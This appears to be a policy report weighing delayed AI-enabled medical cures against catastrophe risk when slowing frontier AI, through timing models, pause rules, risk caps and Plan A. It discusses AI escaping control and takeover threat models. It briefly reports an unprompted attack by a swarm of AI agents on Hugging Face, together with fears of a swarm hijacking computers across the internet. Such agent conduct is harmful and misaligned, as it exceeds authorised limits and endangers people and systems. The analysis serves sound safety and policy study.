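The second row shows that, for a given risk, people who expect less from medicine should wait longer. A one-in-five chance of death might be worth accepting for 1,360 extra years of life, but not for 20. Taken alone, believing in the cures favours launching sooner. But an AI too weak to stop ageing is probably also less dangerous, and halving the initial risk cuts the wait from 10.8 years to 4.2. If the risk were about a third as high, at 6.9%, the best wait would be 0.7 years again.

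A roughly threefold difference in risk therefore offsets the difference between 60 years of life and 1,400. Suppose someone starts with the modest view in the third row and then becomes convinced that AI will be able to cure ageing. They should want to launch sooner if they think the extra capability raises the risk from 10% to 20%, but wait more than twice as long as before if they think it raises the risk to 50%. Nobody knows how steeply risk rises with capability, so expecting AI to cure ageing doesn't settle whether to launch sooner or later.

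### A century of cures, one year late

If AI fits ten years of medical progress into every year, a one-year pause delays a cure by less than a year, not by ten. Suppose human researchers would find a particular cure in 2090, and AI that works ten times as fast arrives in 2030. The remaining 60 years of research then take six, and patients get the cure in 2036. If a pause holds the AI back until 2031, they get it near the end of 2036, because researchers have done another year of ordinary work in the meantime. The lives lost to the pause are those of patients who die in those eleven months or so, not of everyone who would have died over a decade.

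At any moment during the climb, medicine in the delayed world may be behind by almost ten years of progress at the old pace. But it reaches the same level less than a year later, because progress is just as fast after the pause.

Compressing medical progress into fewer years makes the deaths from a delay come sooner. Suppose new treatments will eventually prevent 20 million deaths a year. If they spread steadily over 50 years, a one-year delay leads to 3.8 million deaths in the first ten years. If they spread over ten years, it leads to 19 million in the same period. The total eventually reaches 20 million in both cases (the report's own calculation), but the faster rollout makes delay look worse to anyone who gives less weight to later years.

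Each further increase in how much AI is expected to speed up medicine also adds less to the estimated number of lives lost to delay, because delaying AI by a year can't set medicine back by more than a year. The estimate can still rise if faster AI finds treatments that slower AI would miss, such as a cure for ageing, but it can't exceed 62 million lives a year.

This limit applies only if the pause ends on time. Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding to make it permanent. He also says that chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, so that AI leaps ahead when it ends. Patients would then lose less time than the pause lasted, but the leap might be more dangerous than steady progress.

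Delaying a training run can also set back AI progress by much less than the length of the delay. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that delaying a large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. Such a delay would lead to few additional deaths, but it would also add very little safety.

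### Less time to test and respond

Faster progress brings cures sooner, but it also leaves people less time to notice problems and deal with them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the discoveries and inventions of 1925 to 2025 happening in a single decade. At that speed, less than eight months would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic bomb test. Governments took 23 years after that test to open the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature. If diplomacy had kept its usual pace while technology advanced ten times faster, the world would have gone through 230 years' worth of new technology in that time (the report's own calculations).

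Besides AI escaping control, MacAskill and Moorhouse are concerned about new weapons of mass destruction, dictators who no longer need human supporters, and decisions about the moral status of digital minds. They think people can't leave all of these problems to a later and wiser AI, because some choices will have to be made before it exists. They mostly advise preparing now, which is compatible with slowing AI but doesn't require it.

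In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that in four years AI models have gone from barely producing a working line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A parliament that takes three years to pass a law would be regulating systems that no longer resemble the ones it studied.

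Extra time for safety research is worth more when there is less of it. Suppose again that the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth with each year of research. If the launch is ten years away, the risk will be 7% by then, and an eleventh year would remove another 0.7 percentage points. That is close to the highest break-even figure, 0.76 points, which assumes that medicine prevents every death. If faster progress brings the launch to one year away, the risk at launch will be 18%, and a second year would remove 1.8 points, more than twice that break-even figure (the report's own calculation). The maximum number of lives lost to a year's delay is the same in both cases.

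AI could speed up safety research too. If it did ten years of safety work in that one year, the launch would be as safe as in the slow scenario, and the danger from haste would disappear. But each extra month of delay would also achieve far more. At that speed, one more month would cut the risk by almost 0.6 points, about nine times the reduction required at the ceiling (the report's own calculation). The ability to automate safety research is therefore as good a reason to make sure there is a short pause as it is to expect that one will be enough.

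The last row of the table shows a similar effect. Raising safety progress from 10% to 20% a year lengthens the best wait from 0.7 years to 3.2, because each year of waiting then improves safety more. Only much faster safety progress would shorten the wait again.

All of this assumes that safety research speeds up about as much as everything else. AI can quickly run experiments on other AI systems and search code for flaws, but it can't quickly show how a system behaves over five years of use. People may also be unwise to trust an AI's verdict on its own successors. Lifland calls the companies' plans for automating safety research "nebulous". If capabilities advance ten times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, the launch becomes more dangerous even though safety research has sped up.

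### How Amodei came to want a slowdown

Amodei is more committed to the premise of fast medical progress than anyone else calling for slower AI progress. His 2024 forecast of 5 to 10 years counted from the arrival of powerful AI, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he counts from the present. He also has personal reasons to hurry. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived a cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago.

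Two things changed his mind about speed. The first was the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which he says has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. The second was an unprompted attack in July by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

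He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people proposed one, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from such simple models. He compares this to trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He calls present models an almost endless source of insight, and believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

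This is consistent with what Amodei says about medicine. A two-year delay would move his forecast for curing most diseases from 5 to 10 years to 7 to 12. At the ceiling, the delay would have to remove about 1.5 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile, counting only people now alive. That is three tenths of a total risk of 5%, which is surely less than a great reduction, but three quarters of a total risk of 2% (the report's own calculations). Amodei gives no figure for the risk in the essay's discussion of extra time, so readers can't check whether the delay would be worthwhile by his own numbers.

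The argument is weaker on whether a year or two would be enough. Amodei expects rapid safety progress because models now display the faults that researchers need to study. That makes the research possible, but it doesn't show how quickly the research will succeed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that the risk from AI is not fixed but depends on how carefully people build it, and that the right choices can make it very small. He therefore considers a complete halt not only infeasible but undesirable, since it would delay AI's benefits and could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. In Bostrom's terms, he hopes that better safeguards, as well as the passage of time, will lower the starting risk.

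Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good engineering practice and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. Lifland disagrees with Amodei on similar grounds and says making the risk very small would take many years, not one or two. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. Neither criticism depends on doubting that AI could produce the cures.

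### Why Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban

In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say it would be a great tragedy if humanity never created superintelligence. Yudkowsky spent several years trying to create AI as quickly as possible before he concluded that making it safe was a separate and difficult problem. They accept that superintelligence could help cure cancer, heart disease and ageing far sooner. But they argue that delaying it would not cause extra deaths, because superintelligence would kill the same people anyway.

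They argue that it is a false dichotomy to say we must either gamble now or never have the benefits. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's 97% figure, but not of his timing model.

The timing model supports advocates of a long ban if they are right about the danger. If someone puts the risk of a launch today at 99% and thinks research lowers it by only 1% a year, the best wait is about 36 years, even though the model counts only people now alive. Someone who starts at 5% should launch at once (the report's own calculations). A decades-long ban is therefore reasonable under the first estimate and a terrible mistake under the second, even if both people expect the same medical progress.

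Yudkowsky and Soares also propose alternatives for the sick. Ordinary biomedical research would continue, and AI designed for narrow medical purposes could speed it up. They recommend brain preservation, a relative of cryonics, for people who die in the meantime. They think these methods together give dying people better odds than a rogue superintelligence would.

Brain preservation and drugs designed with AI's help are clearly better options than superintelligence if it is almost certain to kill everyone, but they look much worse if it has an 80% chance of curing ageing. Nobody has revived a preserved brain, and the drugs that AI has helped design so far suggest a modest improvement in medicine. Someone with advanced cancer in 2026 will probably not live to benefit from either.

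Better medicine without superintelligence would greatly strengthen the case for waiting. If earlier AI halved mortality before the launch, the best wait in the table would rise from 0.7 years to 6.6. People could then already expect 80 years of life, so if superintelligence offered only 60, they would be better off never launching it (the report's own calculation).

Bostrom goes further, suggesting that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without AGI, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a very safe launch. Fewer people would die in that time than die in ten years at present rates. A treatment wouldn't have to exist yet, because people who expect one soon already risk less by waiting.

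He doubts that this will happen shortly before AGI, since new treatments have to go through long trials, and he thinks a sudden rise in deaths from weapons or war is more likely. Doubling mortality removes the wait in the base case. This is an odd result for anyone who fears those systems, because the remedy for dangerous AI would be launching a more powerful one. It makes sense only if the more powerful AI would restore order and the weaker systems can't be slowed.

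### Granting the premise and asserting it

Writers can use the premise that AI would speed up medical progress without believing it. Yudkowsky and Soares could grant that a superintelligence would be able to develop any cure, because they argue that a misaligned one wouldn't provide it. Bostrom assumes rapid medical progress in his model, though he also says in the introduction that superintelligence would enormously accelerate medicine. In his 2024 essay, Amodei assumed for the sake of argument that powerful AI would arrive fairly soon, but he argued for his own view of what it could do.

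People who want to slow AI down often grant that it will bring fast medical progress, because granting this does little to weaken their case. Their case would be stronger if the cures disappointed and the danger stayed the same. People who want to speed AI up for the sake of patients need the prediction of fast progress to be true, or at least likely enough to matter.

When critics of the AI companies repeat the claim that AI could cure most diseases, they may only be conceding it, so their agreement shouldn't count as extra evidence. But a critic who dismisses the cures as marketing and also expects AI to overpower humanity needs to explain why AI would be capable of overpowering humanity but not of curing most diseases. The two beliefs are compatible, since destroying things is often easier than repairing them.

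The companies' own statements also need caution, because a laboratory can benefit when people think its product is powerful, whether they find that hopeful or frightening. The Indian Express notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. A column carried by The Irish Times lists motives that a cynic might see in calls for a slowdown: the companies may want to escape an expensive race, form a cartel, head off outside regulation or emphasise their importance for national security. The columnist considers these suspicions natural but supports slowing down anyway, because other industries that could do great harm, such as banking and drug manufacturing, face regulation too.

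Amodei's forecast and his warning therefore both need support from people with less at stake, although none of this shows that he is wrong or insincere. Clinical trials can eventually provide that support for the medical forecast, but there may be no equivalent test of the risk of catastrophe that people could safely run.

### If progress is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise of fast progress. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and the spread of those applications through society. Methods may improve quickly, but organisations have to change how they work before they benefit, and they do this especially slowly where mistakes could kill people, as in medicine.

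Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superintelligence is a useful way to think about the future. They expect people to keep control of AI through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and access limits. They would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who can develop AI.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI is unlikely to kill everyone and people will have decades to adapt, so a pause would achieve less. Fewer people would also die because of the delay. On the low assumption about medicine, the break-even risk reduction is about a twenty-fifth of the figure at the ceiling. A more modest view of AI therefore counts against a pause only if it shrinks the risk that a pause could remove by a larger proportion than it shrinks the medical benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor probably think it does, and they also object that restrictions could concentrate AI in a few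 hands and make society more fragile.

The evidence so far fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of medicine better than their account of control. AI-designed drugs are still moving through trials at close to the usual speed. But the attack on Hugging Face suggests that the usual precautions can fail when many capable agents work together. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the attack killed nobody and was the kind of security failure that companies know how to investigate and fix.

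They might also be right that treatments will reach hospitals slowly but wrong to expect the same of harms. A new treatment spreads only as fast as regulators, doctors and budgets allow, but a dangerous AI system or an engineered virus can spread without anyone's approval. This combination would be the worst for the argument that delay leads to deaths, because people would face most of the risk of rapid progress while still waiting decades for the cures.

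## Slowing frontier AI while medical research continues

If frontier AI development slowed, hospitals, universities and drug companies would keep the AI they already have, and they could use more of it if developers used less computing power to build the next model. The argument that delaying AI causes deaths assumes that treatments would be delayed by about as long as AI, but the actual delay depends on how much medicine needs stronger AI and on what a pause forbids. The calculations in this section are the report's own unless credited otherwise.

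### How far existing AI could go

Daniel Kokotajlo leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him, he expects that AI frozen at today's capabilities would still bring a transformation on the scale of the internet over 20 years. A columnist for Semafor also thinks current models could drive years of innovation, given enough new data centres, though neither claim is specifically about medicine.

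*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey, comes closest to estimating the medical effect of slower AI progress. About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. More than two fifths of the improvement expected with rapid progress would therefore happen with slow progress too. But slow progress is not a pause, and doctors can already treat all three diseases, so the forecast is weak evidence about cancer or ageing.

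Existing AI can be added to the earlier formula for how far a delay sets medicine back. Suppose frontier AI would make medical research *k* times as fast, and the AI that researchers can use during the delay makes it *j* times as fast. A delay of *T* years then sets treatments back by

*T* × (1 − *j*/*k*)

The table uses the middle assumption about medicine, with *k* at 5 and 20 million deaths averted a year at full effect. The values of *j* are illustrative.

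| Speed of medical research during a one-year delay | Setback to treatments | Deaths from the delay | Break-even risk reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speed | 9.6 months | 16 million | 0.20 |
| 1.5 times | 8.4 months | 14 million | 0.17 |
| 2 times | 7.2 months | 12 million | 0.15 |
| 4 times | 2.4 months | 4 million | 0.05 |

If today's models speed up medicine by half, a pause in frontier AI still leads to seven eighths as many deaths as it would without them. Today's models are a good substitute for frontier AI only for people who expect little from frontier AI. If only a much stronger system could find a particular treatment, today's models may be no substitute at all.

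### Moving computing power to medicine

In November 2026, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in Townhall that AI companies should work on curing disease instead of racing to build self-improving AI. He cites an estimate that frontier developers spend less than 40% of their computing power on running models for users. He wants each developer to promise to raise that share to at least 75%, and says compliance could be checked by the outside evaluators that developers have already agreed to let in. He also wants the Genesis Mission, a federal programme for AI in science, to aim to cure cancer before President Trump's term ends. Developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing power to the programme, about a third of what the National Cancer Institute spends in a year.

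Thayer's rule would slow frontier AI considerably. Cutting AI research from 60% of total computing power to 25% would slow it by about a third if its speed rises with the square root of the computing power it uses, as Li Gan assumes in his model of pacing.

The rule would do less for medicine, because most users are not medical researchers. If researchers account for 1% of customers' use, raising the customers' share of all computing power from 40% to 75% would raise the researchers' share from 0.4% to 0.75%. Reserving 1% of all computing power for medical researchers would help more and leave the other 99% for any purpose.

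Thayer answers sceptics who remember earlier wars on cancer by arguing that a lack of computation may now hold back biomedical discovery more than a lack of ideas does. This is possible for some tasks, such as screening molecules, but much less plausible for cancer treatment as a whole. Cancer drugs spend more than ten years in trials on average, so any drug that cures cancer before 2029 is probably in trials already.

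### Stopping at human level

The AI Futures Project presents its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down and inspect each other's data centres, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Most of the medical gains come from AI much more advanced than today's.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the timetable in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). AI keeps improving under supervision until the mid-2030s, when the two countries pause its development at about the level of the best human experts. They then use huge numbers of these AIs to work out how to make superintelligence safe and to solve most other problems. Alexander thinks this would bring cures for cancer by 2035, which he contrasts with a disaster in 2033 if nobody slows down.

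The 2035 date leaves almost no time for trials. But if medicine needs only human-level AI researchers, not superintelligence, patients would wait about five extra years under the plan instead of ten. On the middle assumption, and ignoring medical progress in the meantime, that means 100 million deaths instead of 200 million, and the break-even risk reduction falls from 2.4 percentage points to 1.2.

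According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if countries follow the plan. He compares this to Russian roulette but considers every alternative worse. For someone who puts the risk at full speed at 75%, a figure the group behind the plan uses as an example, a drop to 15% would be far more than enough to justify the delay. Someone who puts the risk at 4% would need the plan to remove about a third of it to justify the delay. The group gives the plan, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening.

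### Exempting biology models

Another option is to restrict general AI and leave specialised medical AI alone, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, helps drug researchers around the world but can't write software or make plans. Such models usually need far less computing power than frontier models, so a limit on the largest training runs wouldn't affect them.

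Narrow models do only parts of a biologist's job, while Amodei's forecast depends on AI that can direct whole research programmes. An AI that could direct a biology laboratory could probably direct an AI laboratory too, so governments would find it hard to allow one and forbid the other. An exemption for narrow models would therefore preserve roughly the benefit in the low version of the medical premise, 2.5 million lives a year, but little of the additional benefit in the middle or high versions.

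Narrow models are also dangerous. Astral Codex Ten warns that someone could use the technology behind cancer cures to make biological weapons or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Under Plan A, governments would confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that every party could monitor.

Developers can reduce the danger by leaving out some of the training data. Evo 2's developers, for example, excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from the genomes they trained it on. But they published the model, so someone with the missing data could train the model on it.

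Suppose exempt models eventually save 2.5 million people a year, but also make it easier to engineer a pandemic that kills 100 million. If they raise the chance of such a pandemic by 2.5 percentage points a year, the expected deaths equal the lives saved. Programs that predict protein shapes probably raise the chance by much less than that, but programs that design viruses could raise it by more. Regulators would do better to judge biology models by what they can be used to make than to exempt or restrict them all.

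### Four ways to slow down

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four rules that the American government could apply to AI companies. The proposal doesn't discuss medicine, so the effects on medical work described below are inferences from the rules.

The simplest approach is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, with all of AI companies' computing power going to outside customers. Drug companies could then run existing models on a much larger scale, but nobody would get a better one. Read literally, the rule would also stop an AI company from using its own machines for drug research.

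A second proposal sets minimum shares, for example 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that companies have to publish. Developers of any new medical model would have to compete for the remaining 5%. Companies would also agree not to train on customers' data, so they couldn't use the results that hospitals and laboratories get with their models to improve them. The customer share is close to Thayer's 75%, although he wants cures and the AI Futures Project wants to reduce existential risk.

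Under the third rule, companies would have to wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finished training before using it for AI research. Biologists and doctors could use the newest model immediately. This is the best of the four rules for medicine if auditors can tell medical research from AI research, which may be hard when a drug company is training its own model.

The fourth rule, which the group considers ideal, caps the existential risk that each company may create, for example at 1% a month, as estimated by independent assessors. A company could train and release a powerful medical system whenever the assessors judged it safe enough. But companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and a hostile government could use the assessors to punish a company it disliked. The example cap is also very high. If three companies stayed exactly at the cap for a year, the chance of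 a catastrophe would be about 30%. The group notes that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

Gan tested similar rules under ten sets of assumptions about how safety research works. The table's last column gives the range of his results.

| Rule | What medical users gain or keep | What medical research loses | Change in the chance of catastrophe (percentage points) |
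|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | Existing models, with far more computing power | Better models, and developers' own medical research | Falls by 21 to 68 if the freed power goes to safety research |
| Minimum shares | Existing models, with more computing power | Most new models, and learning from users' results | Falls by 15 to 71 |
| Lag for AI research | The newest models, immediately | Some speed, as new models arrive later | From a fall of 36 to a rise of 12 |
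| Monthly risk cap | Any model that assessors judge safe enough | Models that exceed the cap | From a fall of 74 to a rise of 24 |

The lag harms medical progress least, but it is one of the least reliable ways to reduce risk. It slows AI most at the end, when models are strongest, so the world spends more months with dangerous models. In Gan's main scenario, if safety research achieved nothing in that time, a lag would raise the chance of catastrophe by 17 percentage points and minimum shares would raise it by 5. A rule that favours medicine may therefore also need a safety requirement, which the AI Futures Project allows for.

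### A risk cap with a deadline

Gan mainly asks whether a government can promise both to keep the monthly risk below a cap and to limit the delay. The limit on delay matters because a rival country may overtake the one that slows down. His model starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive work. At full speed, this takes 18 months.

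A company divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. The chance of catastrophe per month is

(danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−*S*)

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Whenever *S* rises by about 0.69, the danger halves.

Gan's scenario caps the combined danger from three companies at 4.9% a month and allows no milestone to come more than 12 months late. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research has to halve the danger almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. That seems to fit within the 30 months of development plus permitted delay, but if safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet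 both limits.

Gan proposes that the company learn first and then develop. For a year, it spends all its computing power on safety. It then follows the original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development takes only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. Both promises hold as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in his full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

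That 13% is a misleading measure of the harm to medicine, because customers get nothing for the first 30 months and later services make up for most of the loss. Better services in year five may satisfy a company, but they don't help a patient who died in year two. Taken literally, the policy would also shut medical researchers out of models they use today.

An exception for medicine would take little away from safety research, however, because in Gan's model extra computing power adds less and less to that research. If the company reserved 5% of its computing power for medical users throughout, the productivity that the policy needs would rise only from 69% of the assumed level to 71%. As computing power grew, that 5% would equal everything the company's customers had at the start after about 19 months.

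If Gan could rule out productivity lower than he assumes, the policy with the smallest loss to customers would be less strict. The company would spend seven and a half months learning and then give customers 39% of its computing power. Customers would lose 4.1% of five-year value, and the risk would again be 8%.

All of these figures rest on assumed inputs, which Gan calls judgments rather than estimates. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. The productivity of safety research comes from the same example, with an added assumption about how the group's risk cap would work.

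The assumption about the productivity of safety research matters more than the assumption about risk. If the risk at full speed were 5% instead of 75%, and every danger in the model shrank in proportion, the learn-first policy would leave a risk of about 0.3%. A year's delay that removed 4.7 percentage points of risk would still be worthwhile at any of the earlier break-even figures. But Gan assumes that safety research at its usual scale removes 8.3% of the remaining danger every month, or 64% a year. Most of the earlier examples used 10% a year, which implies about a tenth of the productivity Gan assumes, far below the level at which both promises are possible.

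### Pausing early or late

Gan finds that the first months of a pause are usually worth most. An extra month of safety research protects people during all later development, but it also means another month of living with the current model. The net benefit of a month's pause is therefore

(share of later danger that the month's research removes) × (danger still to come) − (danger of waiting)

At the start, nearly all the danger lies ahead and the current model is fairly safe. Later, research has less danger left to remove and waiting is riskier. With safety research at its usual scale, a pause that begins after month 16 makes matters worse.

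Bostrom instead recommends a pause just before deployment, because he expects safety research to go faster once scientists can study the finished system. Gan tests this by assuming that stronger models make safety research more productive and that old knowledge becomes less useful as models change. The table shows his results for a one-year pause that moves computing power from AI research to safety.

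| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best time to start | Fall in risk if started at once (points) | Fall in risk at the best time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | At once | 60 | 60 |
| Tripled | All | At once | 60 | 60 |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2 | 44 | 44 |
| Tripled | Half | Month 9 | 45 | 48 |

Waiting makes a substantial difference only when both changes happen together. In general, a later pause is better if the extra protection it gives once it starts outweighs the protection lost beforehand, plus any added danger from waiting with a stronger model. Even then, starting at once is only about three points worse in Gan's example. If the government has promised a monthly cap, a late pause can't undo a breach that has already happened.

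Gan and Bostrom also treat the waiting period differently. In Bostrom's timing model, the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so a finished system is safe while researchers study it. In Gan's, models are dangerous as soon as they exist, and one month at the level of danger reached by the end would carry about a 70% chance of catastrophe. Whether a late pause is wise therefore depends heavily on whether people can contain a finished system, and the attack on Hugging Face is a reason to doubt that they can.

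A later pause delays medical progress less, so it leads to fewer deaths from that delay. If the pause starts when AI can speed up medical progress by half, a year's pause leads to 14 million deaths on the middle assumption. If it starts when AI can make progress four times as fast, a year's pause leads to 4 million. Plan A's main medical advantage is that it slows AI down late, though it also does so because smarter AI can do more of the safety research. The difference of 10 million deaths equals 0.12 percentage points of risk, so it should decide the date only if early and late pauses are almost equally safe.

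### Would a pause end?

Bostrom fears that a temporary moratorium could become permanent. On the middle assumption, a one-year pause leads to 16 million deaths after allowing for ordinary medical research, and a permanent ban leads to 800 million. A 2% chance that the pause becomes permanent therefore roughly doubles the expected number of deaths.

A permanent pause would also remove the risk from AI. If a launch had a 10% chance of killing everyone, never launching would save about 820 million people in expectation, roughly as many as would die because of the pause. So people have the most reason to fear a permanent pause if they think the risk is well below 10%, or if they expect AI to cure ageing.

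The fear has some basis in what supporters of slowing down say. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares, who doubts that Plan A would work but hopes that attempting it would persuade world leaders to shut AI development down. Mowshowitz also reports that the plan's authors reject a shutdown because they think such an agreement would be unstable and hard to win support for. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they think people can slow superintelligence but can't prevent it.

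According to an argument that appeared on LessWrong in November 2026, a pause would break the momentum of investment in AI, and without that momentum the whole effort would end. Whether this would happen depends on the kind of pause. Under the AI Futures Project's halt, companies could sell all their computing power to customers, so they would keep earning. Under Gan's strictest policy, they would have no customers for two and a half years, and investors might well give up. Protecting access for medical users would also protect some of the companies' income.

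Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, responds to the fear that a slowdown would become permanent by saying that people would resume a valuable technology. Two cases from medicine give this claim some support. In 1974, biologists agreed to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They resumed under safety rules within about two years, and by 1982 patients could get human insulin made with the technique. Gene therapy lost much of its backing after a patient died in a trial in 1999, but it recovered, and American regulators approved the first gene therapy for an inherited disease in 2017.

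Both cases support Grace's claim that research resumes, but gene therapy shows that a setback can last many years. Nuclear power is a more discouraging precedent. American utilities ordered almost no new reactors for three decades after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although reactors could have replaced coal plants whose pollution killed people. Advanced AI would probably offer enough wealth and military power to make a permanent stop unlikely, but the people who would benefit most from its medicine might not have the influence to end a pause on time.

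In Plan A, the greater concern is that a pause would end too soon. Astral Codex Ten points out that nuclear arms agreements between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before they expired in 2026, and the Iran deal barely two years. Plan A also assumes that about 1.5% of computing power could stay hidden from inspectors, which might allow a secret project to catch up after ten years or more. It therefore aims to use the time within a decade or two, although Rodriguez and Cox note that it lets the pause continue indefinitely if nobody has learned to make superintelligence safe.

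If the agreement collapsed, countries would restart the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. This stockpile, known as an overhang, could cause the sudden leap in AI that Bostrom warns about. As a remedy, Plan A proposes that the two sides destroy the data centres they built after the deal. Hospitals and drug researchers would by then depend on some of those centres, so destroying them could interrupt medical work as well as the race.

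An overhang can sometimes reduce risk. In Gan's scenario, a one-year pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if nobody learns anything about safety. The company resumes with more computing power, so it spends less time with each dangerous model as capabilities increase. The pause would no longer have this benefit if the danger grew much faster than the speed of development.

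Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, accepts many of these objections and still supports restraint. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but is giving his own views. He argues that if people don't have time to make each new generation of AI safe, they will eventually build one that destroys humanity. AI can help with the safety research, but it also needs time to do it. He says that people who oppose restraint while accepting that survival might require it are in effect planning to die if it does. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would hold back considerably as AI became more powerful, even though people now alive would lose out by getting its benefits later.

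He is much less sure about restraint in practice. Governments can track chips more easily than ideas, and better algorithms make any hidden chips more dangerous. An international agreement could concentrate power, give an advantage to authoritarian governments, or provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. He particularly emphasizes "building the brakes", which means gaining the ability to slow down if stronger evidence of danger appears. Having that ability doesn't delay any treatments until someone uses it.

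Carlsmith also distinguishes between halting progress, which he calls red-lighting, and approving further steps once they are safe enough, which he calls green-lighting. A halt is easier to agree on, because countries might have to share their algorithms and other secrets to approve new systems together, and he thinks they would be reluctant to. But patients need the approvals as well as the halt. If governments pause AI without a procedure for judging when it is safe enough, they will have no agreed way to end the pause, even after researchers have solved the problem that justified it.

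## Who bears the cost, and who may decide

A pause in AI development can be expected to save more lives than it loses and still be bad for the people who die during it. Most of them will be old or ill, while people with decades left to live gain the most from the lower risk of catastrophe. The total numbers of lives saved and lost don't show this conflict or who has the right to settle it. The calculations in this section are the report's own unless credited otherwise.

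### A 20-year-old and an 80-year-old

Bostrom's simplest comparison also works for one person at a time. Suppose someone expects *L*₀ more years of life without superintelligence and *L*₁ more after a successful launch. Launching now is better for them than never launching if the chance that it kills everyone is below

1 − *L*₀ / *L*₁

The death rates in the table are assumptions, chosen to be close to the life tables of rich countries. The chance of dying is 0.1% a year until age 35 and then doubles every eight years. The last two rows use Bostrom's timing model with these death rates, safety progress of 10% a year, and 1,400 years of life after a successful launch.

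| | 20-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years left without superintelligence | 60 | 10 |
| Chance of dying in the next year | 0.1% | 5% |
| Highest acceptable risk if medicine halves death rates | 12% | 32% |
| Highest acceptable risk if medicine adds 20 years | 25% | 67% |
| Highest acceptable risk if medicine stops ageing | 96% | 99% |
| Best wait if the risk is 20% today | 25 years | None |
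| Best wait if the risk is 50% today | 29 years | 3 years |

If medicine would stop ageing, the 80-year-old and the 20-year-old should both accept almost any risk rather than never launch AI. But at a risk of 20%, the 80-year-old should want to launch today, while the 20-year-old should want to wait until middle age. The 80-year-old has a 5% chance of dying during each year of delay, so a year's wait is worthwhile for them only if it removes almost five percentage points of risk. A tenth of a point is more than enough for the 20-year-old, so the earlier ceiling of 0.76 points is an average over people with very different thresholds.

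Slow clinical trials weaken the 80-year-old's reason to hurry. On these assumptions, an 80-year-old has a 46% chance of living another ten years. If the treatment that adds 20 years arrives ten years after the launch, the highest risk they should accept falls from 67% to 48%. The 20-year-old's limit hardly changes, because they will almost certainly still be alive when the treatment arrives.

Bostrom expects similar conflicts between the sick and the healthy, and between people with miserable lives and people with comfortable ones. He adds that what people say they want may not match these calculations, because they may disagree about the risk or care about grandchildren or future generations.

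### Priority to the worse off

Many philosophers and economists think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. This view is called prioritarianism, and Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch. People who are poor, ill or unhappy have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. The old and the sick may also not survive long enough to benefit from a later, safer launch.

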